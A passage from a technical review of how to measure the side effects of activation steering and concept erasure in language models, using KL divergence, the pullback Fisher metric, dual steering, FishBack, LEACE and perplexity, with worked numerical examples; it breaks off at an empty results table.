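Measuring KL on unrelated text roughly excludes the intended change. A truthfulness edit should barely alter predictions on ordinary web pages, so most of the KL there is probably from side effects. This works less well for a concept like gender, which comes up on a large share of web pages. Even a gender edit with no side effects will produce a sizeable KL, so one has to separate the intended change from the side effects within each prediction.

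### On-target and off-target KL

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* defines an off-target distribution by pairing tokens that differ only in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother". Each pair counts as a single outcome, here "parent", and tokens outside the pairs, such as "friend", stay as they are. The off-target distribution gives the probabilities of these outcomes. A separate concept distribution describes how each pair's probability is divided between its two members.

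If the division is the same in every pair, the probability of a paired token is the product of its pair's probability and the concept probability. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the KL splits in two:

total KL = m × (KL between the concept distributions) + (KL between the off-target distributions),

where m is the probability the original model gives to all paired tokens together. The first term is the on-target part and the second is the off-target KL.

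For example, suppose the text so far is "He is my", and an edit is meant to turn male words into female ones. The table shows the original prediction and four possible edits. Its last column uses a different definition, from *FishBack*.

| | father | mother | friend | other | Total KL | Off-target KL | KL over unpaired tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | | |
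| Edit A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.220 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit B | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.311 | 0.092 | 0.115 |
| Edit C | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.115 |
| Edit D | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.253 | 0.033 | 0 |

Edit A is ideal. It raises the share of "mother" within the pair from 25% to 75% and touches nothing else. The KL between those two divisions is 0.549 nats, the pair holds 0.40 of the probability, and 0.40 × 0.549 = 0.220. Edit B makes the same switch but also lets "friend" grow at the expense of everything else. Its off-target part is

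0.40 ln(0.40/0.30) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.60) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.092.

Edit C does the same damage as B but fails to make the switch, since "father" is still three times as likely as "mother". Yet C has a much lower total KL than A. Someone choosing between them by total KL alone would therefore pick C, even though A makes the switch and does no damage.

Matching the on-target effect removes this problem, at least for forward KL. Edits A, B and D all bring the share of "mother" to 75%, and m is the same for every edit because it comes from the original model, so the on-target term is 0.220 for all three. Any difference in their total KL comes from off-target KL.

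Reverse KL lacks this property, as *The Information Geometry of Softmax* points out, because m in reverse KL is the probability the edited model gives to the pairs. An edit can therefore lower its reverse KL by moving probability away from the pairs. Edit D cuts the pair's probability from 0.40 to 0.28, and its reverse KL is 0.185, compared with 0.220 for the harmless edit A. This is a good reason to prefer forward KL when comparing edits on total KL.

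In practice, probability will rarely be divided the same way within every pair. After "He is my", the odds of "father" over "mother" need not equal the odds of "brother" over "sister". The off-target KL is still well defined because it depends only on each pair's total probability, and the rest of the KL becomes a weighted sum with one term per pair. But that remainder is no longer purely on-target. Few people would call an edit clean if it switched "father" to "mother" and left "brother" alone, yet its off-target KL would be zero.

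*FishBack* excludes the concept tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one before computing the KL. This misses a side effect of edit D, which lowers the pair's probability by 0.12 and makes "friend" and "other" each a fifth more likely. Their ratio stays at two to one, so the rescaled distributions are identical and the measured damage is zero, even though the model has become noticeably less likely to mention a parent.

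The relation between the two definitions is exact. The off-target KL from the pairing method equals

The KL divergence between the two next-token distributions is the sum of three terms: (KL of the split between paired and unpaired tokens) + m × (KL among the pairs) + (1 − m) × (KL over unpaired tokens only).

*FishBack* uses the last KL without its weight, so its figure for edit B is 0.115 rather than 0.092. This measure can't detect leakage in proportion or movement between pairs, such as "father" turning into "aunt". However, it needs only a list of concept tokens, not the counts for each pair. The paper's experiments also compare methods at matched concept change, so an edit like C would get no advantage from leaving the output unchanged.

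Neither definition captures every side effect. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* warns that the ranking of off-target outcomes can change even when the KL is low, and reports rank changes separately. For example, if an edit swaps the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, 0.41 and 0.39, the KL is only 0.001 nats, but a model that always picks the most likely token would now choose a different one.

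Both definitions also require the concept to show up in single tokens. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* used more than 300 token pairs for concepts such as verb tense and English versus French. No list of token pairs would capture truthfulness or refusal, because they are properties of whole answers.

### What an average hides

Li and colleagues' results illustrate how much KL can depend on the text used to measure it. For comparison with steering, they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA answers. Training on the answers alone raised the KL drastically, so they alternated it with ordinary training on web text from the same collection they used to measure KL. The share of true answers rose to 47.1%, close to the 49.1% from steering, at a KL of 0.01 instead of 0.40. The low KL shows that the model's behaviour barely changed on the kind of text it had been trained on. On the TruthfulQA questions,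 it did worse than the steered model, scoring 36.1% against 43.5% on a measure that also rewards informative answers and so penalises "I have no comment".

The particular passages used probably matter less than the kind of text they come from. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) found that different random sets of 10,000 passages from one large corpus gave very similar KLs between models. They did not test text from a different domain.

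An average can also hide rare, large shifts. Suppose one edit gives a KL of 0.02 at each of 1,000 positions, and another gives a KL of 2 at ten positions and zero at the rest. Both average 0.02, but the first probably makes no visible difference, while the second could change ten words.

Fine-tuning can produce the second pattern. *Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, measuring divergence on the fine-tuned models' own solutions to competition mathematics problems. Divergence was near zero at over 83% of positions with one training method and over 98% with another. The few remaining positions accounted for most of the benefit. When the original model wrote the solution but the fine-tuned model supplied a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy rose towards the fine-tuned model's level. When the fine-tuned model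 wrote the solution but the original model supplied a similarly small fraction, accuracy fell back to the original model's level.

The effects of representation edits may not be as sparse. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions in the same study, and a steering vector added at every token might do so too. This is easy to check because the procedure already computes a KL divergence at every position. Reporting the 99th percentile alongside the mean would be enough to distinguish sparse changes from widespread ones.

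Divergence also varies with position in the response. In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence was highest near the start, fell through the middle, and rose a little at the end. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that the KL between original and steered chat models was largest in the first few tokens of the reply. Those tokens often determine what kind of reply follows, but an average over a long reply gives them little weight. An average over web pages leaves them out, since a web page has no reply.

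### Errors that build up in generation

When KL is measured on a fixed text, it rises at any position where the edited model gives too much probability to a wrong word, but the model still predicts the next word from the correct text. In actual use, the model may write the wrong word and then has to continue from it.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analyse this problem for language models in general. They compare a model with an "oracle" that writes ideal text, and define the error at each step as KL(oracle ‖ model). With the original model as the oracle and the edited one as the model, that is the forward KL of the fixed-text procedure. Let ε be its average over text the oracle writes, and let T be the length of the text. The total error over text the model itself writes then satisfies

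Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε.

The lower bound assumes that mistakes don't compound, while the upper bound assumes that each one makes later ones more likely, so the error per step grows in proportion to the length. For an ε of 0.05 nats and a reply of 200 tokens, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 2,000 nats. Fixed-text KL measures ε but doesn't determine where in that range the total falls.

To see where real models fall between these bounds, Arora and colleagues had the small version of GPT-2 continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on those articles as a stand-in for the oracle. They describe the growth of the error as near-quadratic, but the total was much closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound, which was about 500 times Tε. The total exceeded Tε by 39% when the model sampled tokens at random from its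 predictions, by 61% when it always took the most likely token, and by 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for a small model trained to imitate a larger one. The accumulated KL was higher when the small model continued its own text than when it followed reference answers, and the difference grew as the text got longer.

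These studies concern training rather than edits, so the effects of an edit could compound more or less than they suggest. A steering vector applied at every token might compound more, because it keeps pushing in the same direction however far the text has drifted. Computing the KL on text that the edited model generates accounts for this compounding, but it takes more compute and scores each edit on different text, which makes close comparisons noisier.

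### Reading the size of a KL

Whether 0.40 is a lot depends on what one compares it with. Kishino and colleagues provide some reference points by estimating the KL between many pairs of models, in bits per byte of text so that models with different tokenizers are comparable. The medians include:

- 0.12 between copies of a 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds
- 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version
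- 0.44 between a model and the same model with its weights rounded to 8 bits
- 2.2 between two models of any type picked at random.

If Li and colleagues' figure for LLaMA is in nats, it equals 0.58 bits per token, or about 0.14 bits per byte, assuming tokens average four bytes. Steering LLaMA towards truth would then have changed its predictions about as much as retraining a small model from a different seed does. The comparison is loose because Kishino and colleagues infer KL from the spread in two models' log-probabilities for whole passages, not from the distributions at each position, and they used different models and a different corpus.

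KL does not measure lost ability. On their scale, the KL between the 410-million-parameter model and one with a billion parameters was 0.28, less than the median for 8-bit rounding. Yet people routinely round weights to 8 bits to save memory and expect to lose little ability, while moving to a model less than half the size usually reduces ability noticeably.

The same KL divergence probably indicates more harm in a strong model than in a weak one. Suppose a weak model's loss is 1 nat per token above the lowest possible, and a strong model's is 0.1 above. An edit that raises both losses by 0.1 nats increases the weak model's gap by a tenth and doubles the strong model's. Each further improvement takes more training compute than the last, so the strong model might lose the benefit of most of its training, while the weak model loses only a little.

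Redundancy may also make average KL understate the damage an edit does to a strong model. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, and a strong model may have several ways of predicting them. An edit could then disable much of what sets the model apart, such as its ability to follow a long proof, while its predictions of easy tokens hardly change and the average KL stays small. This argument rests only on plausibility. Testing it would require comparing KL with the loss of specific abilities in models of different strengths.

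## How an activation change becomes an output change

Running the layers above an edit gives its KL divergence but doesn't explain why one edit changes the output more than another of the same size. For small edits, we can work out the reason by hand. The KL is approximately a squared distance, similar to those that erasure and steering methods minimise, except that the model determines the norm, which changes with the input.

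### The output sensitivity matrix

Let λ be the model's final vector for a token, after layer normalization, and let w_y be the row of the unembedding matrix for token y. The model gives y the probability

p(y) = exp(w_y·λ − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ exp(w_y·λ).

The function A makes the probabilities sum to one. Its gradient is the average unembedding vector under the current predicted distribution, and its matrix of second derivatives, H, is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the same distribution.

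Now move λ to λ + Δ. The log ratio of token y's old probability to its new one is A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − w_y·Δ. Averaging over tokens drawn from the original prediction gives

KL = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ)·Δ.

This is exact. It is the gap between A and its tangent at λ, and for small Δ that gap is about ½ΔᵀHΔ.

An edit at a lower layer changes the activation h by some δ. Let J be the Jacobian of the later layers, meaning the matrix of partial derivatives of λ with respect to h. Then Δ ≈ Jδ, and substituting gives

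KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

G is the output sensitivity matrix, which *FishBack* calls the pullback Fisher metric. The same formula approximates reverse KL, because forward and reverse KL differ only in third-order and higher terms.

To first order, the edit changes token y's score by w_y·Jδ, and δᵀGδ is the variance of that change over tokens drawn from the current prediction. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and an edit raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The variance is 0.01, so the KL is about half that, 0.005 nats. If the edit instead raised both scores by 0.1, the KL would be zero, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

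The length of a step is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the output when G weights directions unequally. With G = diag(4, 0.04), a step of length 0.5 along the first axis changes the output by ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5 nats. A step of length 2 along the second axis is four times as long but changes the output by only ½ × 0.04 × 2² = 0.08 nats.

Real models are far more uneven than this. *FishBack* found that the largest eigenvalue of G in GPT-2 Small was tens of millions of times the smallest. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) estimated the effective number of directions to which the output is sensitive in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The medians ranged from 23 to 47, or roughly 1% of the activation's dimensions. Early layers had 8 to 13 such directions, and late layers had 37 to 97.

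They also tested the formula by pushing activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted KL closely tracked the observed KL. Directions found by subtracting class means had 90% higher sensitivity, √(vᵀGv), than random directions of the same length. KL grows with the square of sensitivity, so a mean-difference vector should cause roughly 3.6 times the KL of a random control edit of equal length. Some of the gap between a steering vector and its random control may therefore reflect general sensitivity and have little to do with the concept.

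### The cheapest step for a fixed concept change

Let q now stand for the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest, so that a small step δ raises the score by q·δ. Suppose steering has to raise it by ρ. If G is invertible, the step with the lowest KL is the one given earlier for steering a single activation, with G as the norm:

δ* = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q), at a cost of ρ² / (2qᵀG⁻¹q).

Any other step that achieves the same concept change has the form δ* + e, where q·e = 0. Substituting this step into ½δᵀGδ gives ½δ*ᵀGδ* + eᵀGδ* + ½eᵀGe. The middle term is zero because Gδ* is a multiple of q, so the total is exactly ½eᵀGe larger than it is for δ*.

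With G = diag(4, 0.04), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1, the two candidates are:

| Step | δ | Length | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest (Euclidean) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.505 |
| Cheapest | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.020 |

The step that changes the output least is 40% longer than the Euclidean step but changes the output about a twenty-fifth as much. *FishBack* proves that if the sensitivities lie between a and b, the Euclidean step changes the output at most (a + b)²/(4ab) times as much as the minimum. That bound is 25.5 here, and q = (1, 1) reaches it, so no other q gives a larger reduction. With q = (1, 0), the two steps are identical, so there is no reduction. The unevenness of G therefore limits the possible reduction, and the direction of q determines how much of it is available.

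The extra side effect, ½eᵀGe, also shows why cosine similarity is a bad way to compare steering vectors. A vector can be nearly perpendicular to the one with the smallest side effect and still have only a slightly larger side effect, if the difference between them lies in directions that barely affect the output.

No step changes the concept for free, however. Shafran and Geva measure a concept by the total probability P of the tokens that express it, and write the first-order change in P as a product of three factors:

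√(δᵀGδ) × √(P(1 − P)) × r.

Here r is the correlation, under the current prediction, between the change in a token's score and whether the token expresses the concept. Since r can't exceed 1, this formula and the KL formula together imply that a small change c in P requires a KL of at least c²/(2P(1 − P)) nats. They also imply that r² is the share of an edit's KL that the concept change required.

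One example uses the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", with edits meant to make the model answer "green". For an edit at the last token, r was 0.14, and for an edit at the earlier word "green", it was 0.88. The squares are 2% and 77%, so by this count side effects would make up nearly all the KL from the edit at the last token and about a quarter of the KL from the edit at "green".

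### Why LEACE can lose

LEACE minimises the average squared movement of the activations for every fixed inner product at once, but this does not make it optimal for G, which varies with the input because J and H do. The proof for LEACE relies on each coordinate's weight being a constant that can be taken outside the average. A weight that varies with the input has to stay inside, so the problem becomes weighted least squares, which generally has a different solution.

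LEACE is still optimal when G varies across inputs, as long as the sensitivity is unrelated to how far an edit moves each input's activation. In that case, the average of G can replace G. This replacement fails when an eraser makes its largest changes on the inputs where the output is most sensitive.

The earlier two-coordinate example can show this. LEACE moves the 80% of inputs with matching signs by 0.4 and the other 20% by 1.6, while the orthogonal projection moves every input by 1. Suppose that G is the identity where the signs agree and ten times the identity where they differ. The average of δᵀGδ is then

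LEACE: 0.8 × 1 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 10 × 2.56 = 5.25

Orthogonal projection: 0.8 × 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 × 1 = 2.80.

The ranking by distance has reversed. Any factor above about 2.15, not just ten, would reverse it. We can also solve for the best affine eraser under these weights. An eraser that leaves x₂ unchanged has to replace x₁ with a multiple of x₂ plus a constant. The best constant is zero, and the best multiple is negative.

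| Eraser | x₁ becomes | Mean squared distance | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.6x₂ | 0.64 | 5.25 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0 | 1.00 | 2.80 |
| Best for these weights | −0.43x₂ | 1.70 | 2.29 |

The eraser that moves the activations furthest produces the smallest KL of the three. The sensitivities are invented, and the quadratic approximation would be less reliable for moves this large in a real model, but the example still shows that a smaller edit distance does not guarantee a smaller KL.

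There is good evidence that G varies a lot in practice. Shafran and Geva computed the direction that best promotes a given concept separately in different contexts, using essentially the cheapest-step formula. In most of their models, the directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept in another. These results don't show whether LEACE's largest moves fall on the most sensitive inputs, which one would have to measure for each model and concept.

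### Dual steering at the output layer

If the edit acts on the final vector λ, there are no later layers, so J is the identity and G equals H. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* solves the steering problem there for steps of any size. Suppose a linear probe β reads the concept, and the edit has to bring the score β·λ to a chosen value. The gradient of the exact KL with respect to the new vector λ′ is ∇A(λ′) − ∇A(λ). At the constrained minimum this has to be a multiple of β, so

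∇A(λ′) = ∇A(λ) + tβ for some number t.

Ordinary steering adds β to the vector λ. Dual steering instead adds β to ∇A(λ), the average unembedding vector under the model's prediction, and then finds the λ′ that produces the new average. The method is named after these averages, which are the "dual" coordinates of the prediction. In practice, it takes many small steps, solving HΔ = εβ for each step Δ and then recomputing H. Each step points in the direction given by the smallest-step formula with G = H.

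The theorem's first part is that dual steering minimises total KL for the required score, provided a minimum exists. Its second part is that dual steering also minimises off-target KL, and this needs two further assumptions:

- The probe is correct everywhere, so all vectors with the same score β·λ give the concept the same probability.
- Every pair of tokens such as "father" and "mother" divides its probability in the same ratio, both at the starting point and at every vector with the required score.

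Under these assumptions, the on-target part of the KL is the same for every candidate, so minimising the total KL minimises the off-target part. The assumption about the probe is strict, because a probe trained on a finite sample may measure the concept inaccurately once steering moves activations outside the range of that sample.

The experiments suggest that the method helps even where the assumptions fail. They cover the language model Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with captions. At the same concept probability, dual steering generally preserved the off-target distribution better than adding the probe vector β did. One text ended in "to build and", where the model expected a verb such as "maintain" or "operate". Adding β to get the third-person form moved a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly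 to "maintains" and "operates". In MetaCLIP-2, adding β to change a cat into a dog passed through a stage where the best match was a picture of both.

Ordinary steering does nearly as well when the total probability of the token pairs stays roughly constant, as it often does if the steering vector is a plain difference between mean activations.

### FishBack at intermediate layers

Most steering acts well below the output layer, where J matters. *FishBack* bases its steps there on the formula for the step with the smallest side effects, and recomputes q and G as the activation changes. It does this exactly for GPT-2 Small. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, forming J would take thousands of passes through the model at each step, so *FishBack* estimates the 50 leading directions of G at the starting point, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens, and keeps J fixed while updating H.

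The tests cover three verb concepts: third person (run to runs), progressive (run to running) and past tense (run to ran). Each method steers each text until the target form has 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the combined probability of the verb pairs. A search between steps then finds the point where the method reaches the target exactly. At each target, two methods are compared only on texts where both reach it. The table gives the median of each method's off-target KL divided by *FishBack*'s, so values above 1 mean that the other method did more damage.

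| Method compared | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference of one pair of prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Learned edit (ReFT) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Euclidean ablation | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

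At the median, the five existing methods did 1.4 to 6.5 times as much damage as the new one on GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much on the larger models. Individual cases varied a lot, and the simple difference of class means did less damage than the new method in about three cases out of ten on every model. The 6.52 for ActAdd on GPT-2 Small depends heavily on the later layers, because ActAdd reached only one target in eight at layer 3.

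The Euclidean ablation is the most informative row because it runs the same procedure but moves only along q, so the ratio isolates the benefit of using G as the norm. On GPT-2 Small that benefit is modest. Much of the advantage over the weaker methods there probably comes from computing a new q for every input, which the ablation also does. On Qwen the benefit looks larger, but the ablation reached only 23% to 36% of the targets at each layer, so the ratio of 2.45 applies to only a minority of cases.

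The method's step also differs from the theorem's. When G is very uneven, the theorem's direction can have such a small component along q that reaching the target would take impractically long steps. The method therefore fixes the cosine between its step and q, at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models. The rest of the step follows the part of the theorem's direction perpendicular to q.

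A more serious problem is that *FishBack* measures damage only on tokens outside the verb pairs. It argues that these tokens account for most of the off-target change when the concept tokens hold little probability, and reports that its texts meet this condition. But its selection rule implies the opposite, because it accepts a text only if the three likeliest next tokens all belong to the verb pairs and together hold at least 70% of the probability. The reported KL therefore describes how the remaining 30% or less is divided. It leaves out leakage from verbs to other words, which is the main failure that dual steering addressed.

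In the deepest layers tested on the larger models (24 in Llama, 27 in Qwen), the advantage over the Euclidean ablation was no longer statistically significant. *FishBack* attributes this mainly to G's eigenvalues becoming more even with depth, which reduces the largest possible advantage. That explanation fits Llama poorly, because the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue among the retained directions barely changed, from 4,000 at layer 16, where the method still helped, to 3,900 at layer 24. Either ratio allows an almost thousandfold advantage.

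The orientation of q is a better candidate for explaining the missing gain in the deepest layers. Between the earliest and deepest layers tested, the cosine between q and the theorem's optimal direction rose from 0.71 to 0.82 in Llama and from 0.68 to 0.87 in Qwen, so the Euclidean step was already closer to optimal. The method also keeps the cosine between its own step and q at 0.5, which puts its step furthest from the optimal direction in these layers and could explain some of the missing gain.

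Using H directly at intermediate layers avoids computing J, but it works badly. Off-target KL was 1.35 to 2.7 times as high with H as with G on GPT-2 Small, and 1.4 to 3.6 times as high on Qwen. Too few Llama cases reached all their targets to compare H with G.

### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic formula is least reliable for large steps and near-certain predictions, especially when the two occur together. Suppose a token has a probability of 1% and an edit changes its score by 5 while leaving all other scores alone. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.124 nats whether the score rises or falls. Raising the score takes the token to 60%, and the actual divergence is 0.86 nats, about seven times the estimate. Lowering it produces a divergence of only 0.04 nats, about a third of the estimate. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)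 notes that, in general, neither the KL divergence nor its quadratic approximation is an upper bound on the other.

Near-certain predictions also make it hard to find the step that changes the output least for a given change in the concept. If the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the matrix H contains almost no variation except the difference between those two words. The equation HΔ = εβ may then have no solution for a β that points from male to female. Both dual steering and *FishBack* avoid this by adding a small multiple of the identity to the matrix. In dual steering, the first steps then spread the probability over more words until there is some variation in the concept, but these steps no longer keep the change in output to a minimum.

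G can also be small because the activation sits in a flat region. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", where small perturbations of a typical activation have little effect downstream. G computed on a plateau does not show where the plateau ends. Some of this flatness may come from KL itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that KL rose like a step even when activations were moved along a straight line just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to correct the perturbation.

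Still, the formula often gives good directions even when the steps are far too large for it to predict the KL. *FishBack* tested this on small artificial softmax models, for which it could compute the exact answer. Its typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which the theory guarantees the KL value, yet the median cosine between the predicted and the true lowest-KL direction was at least 0.997.

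Entesari and colleagues provide some evidence from a real model. They search for steering vectors, added just before the output layer, that raise a reward model's score for the reply, and they use the quadratic formula as a penalty. On 100 prompts with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, the penalty cut the total length of the steering vectors from 475 to 340 and the KL per reply from 162 to 47.5 nats. Shrinking the original vectors to that length would have cut the KL only to about 83 nats if the KL grew with the square of the length, so the penalty probably also led the search to directions that raise the KL less for the same length. The penalty didn't lower the reward, which was 9.60 with it and 9.31 without.

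### Setting steering strength from a KL budget

The formula can also be used to choose how strongly to steer. For a steering vector v and a KL limit of ε nats, the estimated maximum strength is √(2ε / vᵀGv). With G = diag(4, 0.04) and a limit of 0.001 nats, the maximum step is about 0.022 along the first axis and 0.22 along the second. But the formula can underestimate the KL, so the actual KL may exceed the limit.

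Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derive a true upper bound. The softmax covariance matrix never has an eigenvalue above ½, so the KL is at most a quarter of the squared length of the change in the scores. Let a be the rate at which the scores change at the start of a step along v, and let L limit how fast that rate can itself change. A step of strength γ then changes the scores by at most aγ + ½Lγ², which gives

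KL ≤ ¼(aγ + ½Lγ²)².

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for γ gives the largest strength the bound allows:

γ = (√(a² + 4L√ε) − a) / L.

As L goes to zero, this approaches 2√ε/a. Azizi and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, with ε = 0.001 nats, to make reasoning models write shorter solutions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, steering a 7-billion-parameter model cut the average solution from 3,984 tokens to 1,543, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. When they tried a range of strengths, accuracy began to fall close to the calculated strength.

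That agreement depends on the choice of ε, which the theory doesn't determine. Quadrupling ε would have allowed up to twice the strength, and accuracy dropped significantly before that point. The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in theory, because Azizi and colleagues estimate a as the median over 50 activations, so about half of those activations have a higher value. The bound also covers a change to a single activation, whereas the method edits every token it generates, and later predictions depend on all the edited tokens before them. Even if every token stayed within ε, 1,543 tokens at 0.001 nats each would add up to about 1.5 nats for the whole solution.

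The bound can greatly overestimate the change in output because it counts every token in the vocabulary equally. For example, adding 0.1 to every score in a 100,000-token vocabulary leaves the prediction unchanged, but the bound allows a KL divergence of up to 250 nats.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) avoids both problems by measuring the KL between the original and steered next-token distributions. It tries a fixed list of strengths and keeps the largest one for which this KL stays under a threshold. Each strength tried takes extra computation, but the method needs no estimate of a or L and remains valid for large steps.

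## Perplexity and cross-entropy

Cross-entropy loss compares one model's predictions with a text, whereas KL divergence compares the edited model's predictions with the original model's. The loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next, and perplexity is its exponential. The difference in loss on the same text with and without the edit measures the edit's effect.

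### Scoring only the token that occurred

Let p be the original model's distribution over the next token at one position in a text, and let q be the edited model's. If the next token is y, the edit changes the loss by log(p(y)/q(y)). KL divergence averages this log ratio over the whole vocabulary, weighted by p, instead of using only the token that occurred.

Suppose there are only two tokens, and an edit changes their probabilities from p = (0.5, 0.5) to q = (0.9, 0.1). If the first token always comes next in the text, the loss falls by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 nats, and the edit looks like an improvement. KL(p‖q) depends only on the two distributions, so it is 0.51 nats whatever the text contains.

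| How often the first token occurs | Change in loss (nats) | KL(original ‖ edited) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| 90% | −0.37 | 0.51 |
| 73.2% | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 50% | +0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0% | +1.61 | 0.51 |

The two measures agree at 50%, where the tokens occur as often as the original model predicts. More generally, they agree in expectation on text sampled from the original model. On text sampled from the edited model (the 90% row), the expected change in loss is minus the reverse KL, so the loss falls. If the next token follows some other distribution r, the expected change is KL(r ‖ q) − KL(r ‖ p), which is how much further the edited model is from r than the original model is. In the 73.2% row, the two models are equally far from r, so the loss stays the same even though the edit changed the predictions substantially.

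The gap between the two measures has a simple form. If the edit changes each token's score by s(y), then

expected change in loss = KL + (average of s over p) − (average of s over the tokens that occur).

For a weak edit, the KL shrinks with the square of the edit's strength, while the other terms in the loss change shrink in proportion to the strength itself. Halving the strength therefore cuts the KL to about a quarter and the other terms to about a half. As a result, the loss change from a very weak edit depends mostly on whether the edit happens to correct or worsen the original model's errors on that text. For instance, steering a chat model towards an encyclopedic style could lower its loss on Wikipedia while making its replies worse.

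The loss does have practical advantages over KL. It requires only one probability per position, while KL requires the whole distribution from both models, often more than 100,000 numbers each. It also distinguishes better predictions from worse ones, which KL can't do.

Changes in perplexity are harder to compare across models than changes in loss. A loss increase of 0.1 nats per token multiplies perplexity by 1.105 from any starting point, but a perplexity increase of 1 is hard to interpret without the baseline. Going from 3 to 4 adds 0.29 nats per token, while going from 20 to 21 adds only 0.05. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, and measuring the loss in bits per byte avoids this problem.

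### Two quantities called perplexity

Papers on representation edits use the word "perplexity" for two different measurements:

- Corpus perplexity uses a fixed text, such as a set of Wikipedia articles, and the edited model's probabilities for its tokens.
- Own-text perplexity uses text that the edited model writes, and the original model's probabilities for its tokens.

Corpus perplexity rises when the edited model gives too little probability to ordinary text. Own-text perplexity rises when the edited model writes things the original model would rarely write. They resemble forward and reverse KL respectively, but own-text perplexity also depends on how varied the output is. If Q is the edited model's distribution over whole texts and P the original's, then for texts sampled from Q

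expected negative log-probability under P = KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the edited model's output. The original model's own texts score H(P). An edit can therefore improve on the original's score by making the output more uniform, even as it moves the output away from what the original would write.

Repetitive text is the extreme case. Language models learn that a recently repeated phrase will probably occur again, so the original model soon gives each repetition a high probability. Suppose a ten-token sentence has an average loss of 3 nats per token the first time and 0.05 nats per token each time after that. Twenty copies in a row average about 0.20 nats per token, a perplexity of 1.2. Almost no sensible paragraph would have a perplexity that low. Looping doesn't lower corpus perplexity in this way, but corpus perplexity, like fixed-text KL, can fail to detect it.

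Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) checked for repetition separately from perplexity in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards a verb tense or aspect (whether an action is finished, ongoing or repeated), and counted an output as degenerate if it lacked a verb or repeated its word sequences too often. Steering raised perplexity only slightly in 8 of 14 set-ups for Llama and 11 of 14 for Qwen, which they take as evidence that the edits were targeted.

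Examples from Klerings and colleagues suggest that perplexity can miss side effects of steering. Without steering, Llama answered three differently worded requests for a sentence by writing about a sunset, the sunshine and a workplace policy. When steered towards the present tense, it answered all three with a nearly identical self-description of a 25-year-old. Such sentences are fluent and ordinary, so their perplexity would not be unusually high. Klerings and colleagues noticed the change by reading the outputs, then measured it with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. Steered and unsteered outputs scored 0.56 on average when the task was to write a sentence freely, and 0.77 when it was to put a given sentence into another tense or aspect.

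### Erasing part of speech from every layer

The largest cross-entropy test of erasure is the "concept scrubbing" experiment in *LEACE*. It removed linearly readable part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer of seven language models. A tagging program labelled text resembling each model's training data. The experiment used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to measure the loss. It compared LEACE with another erasure method, full-rank SAL, and with a control that projected out as many random directions as the concept occupies, choosing new ones for each batch of text.

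The losses below are in bits per byte. The last column is the loss of a "unigram" model, which ignores context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
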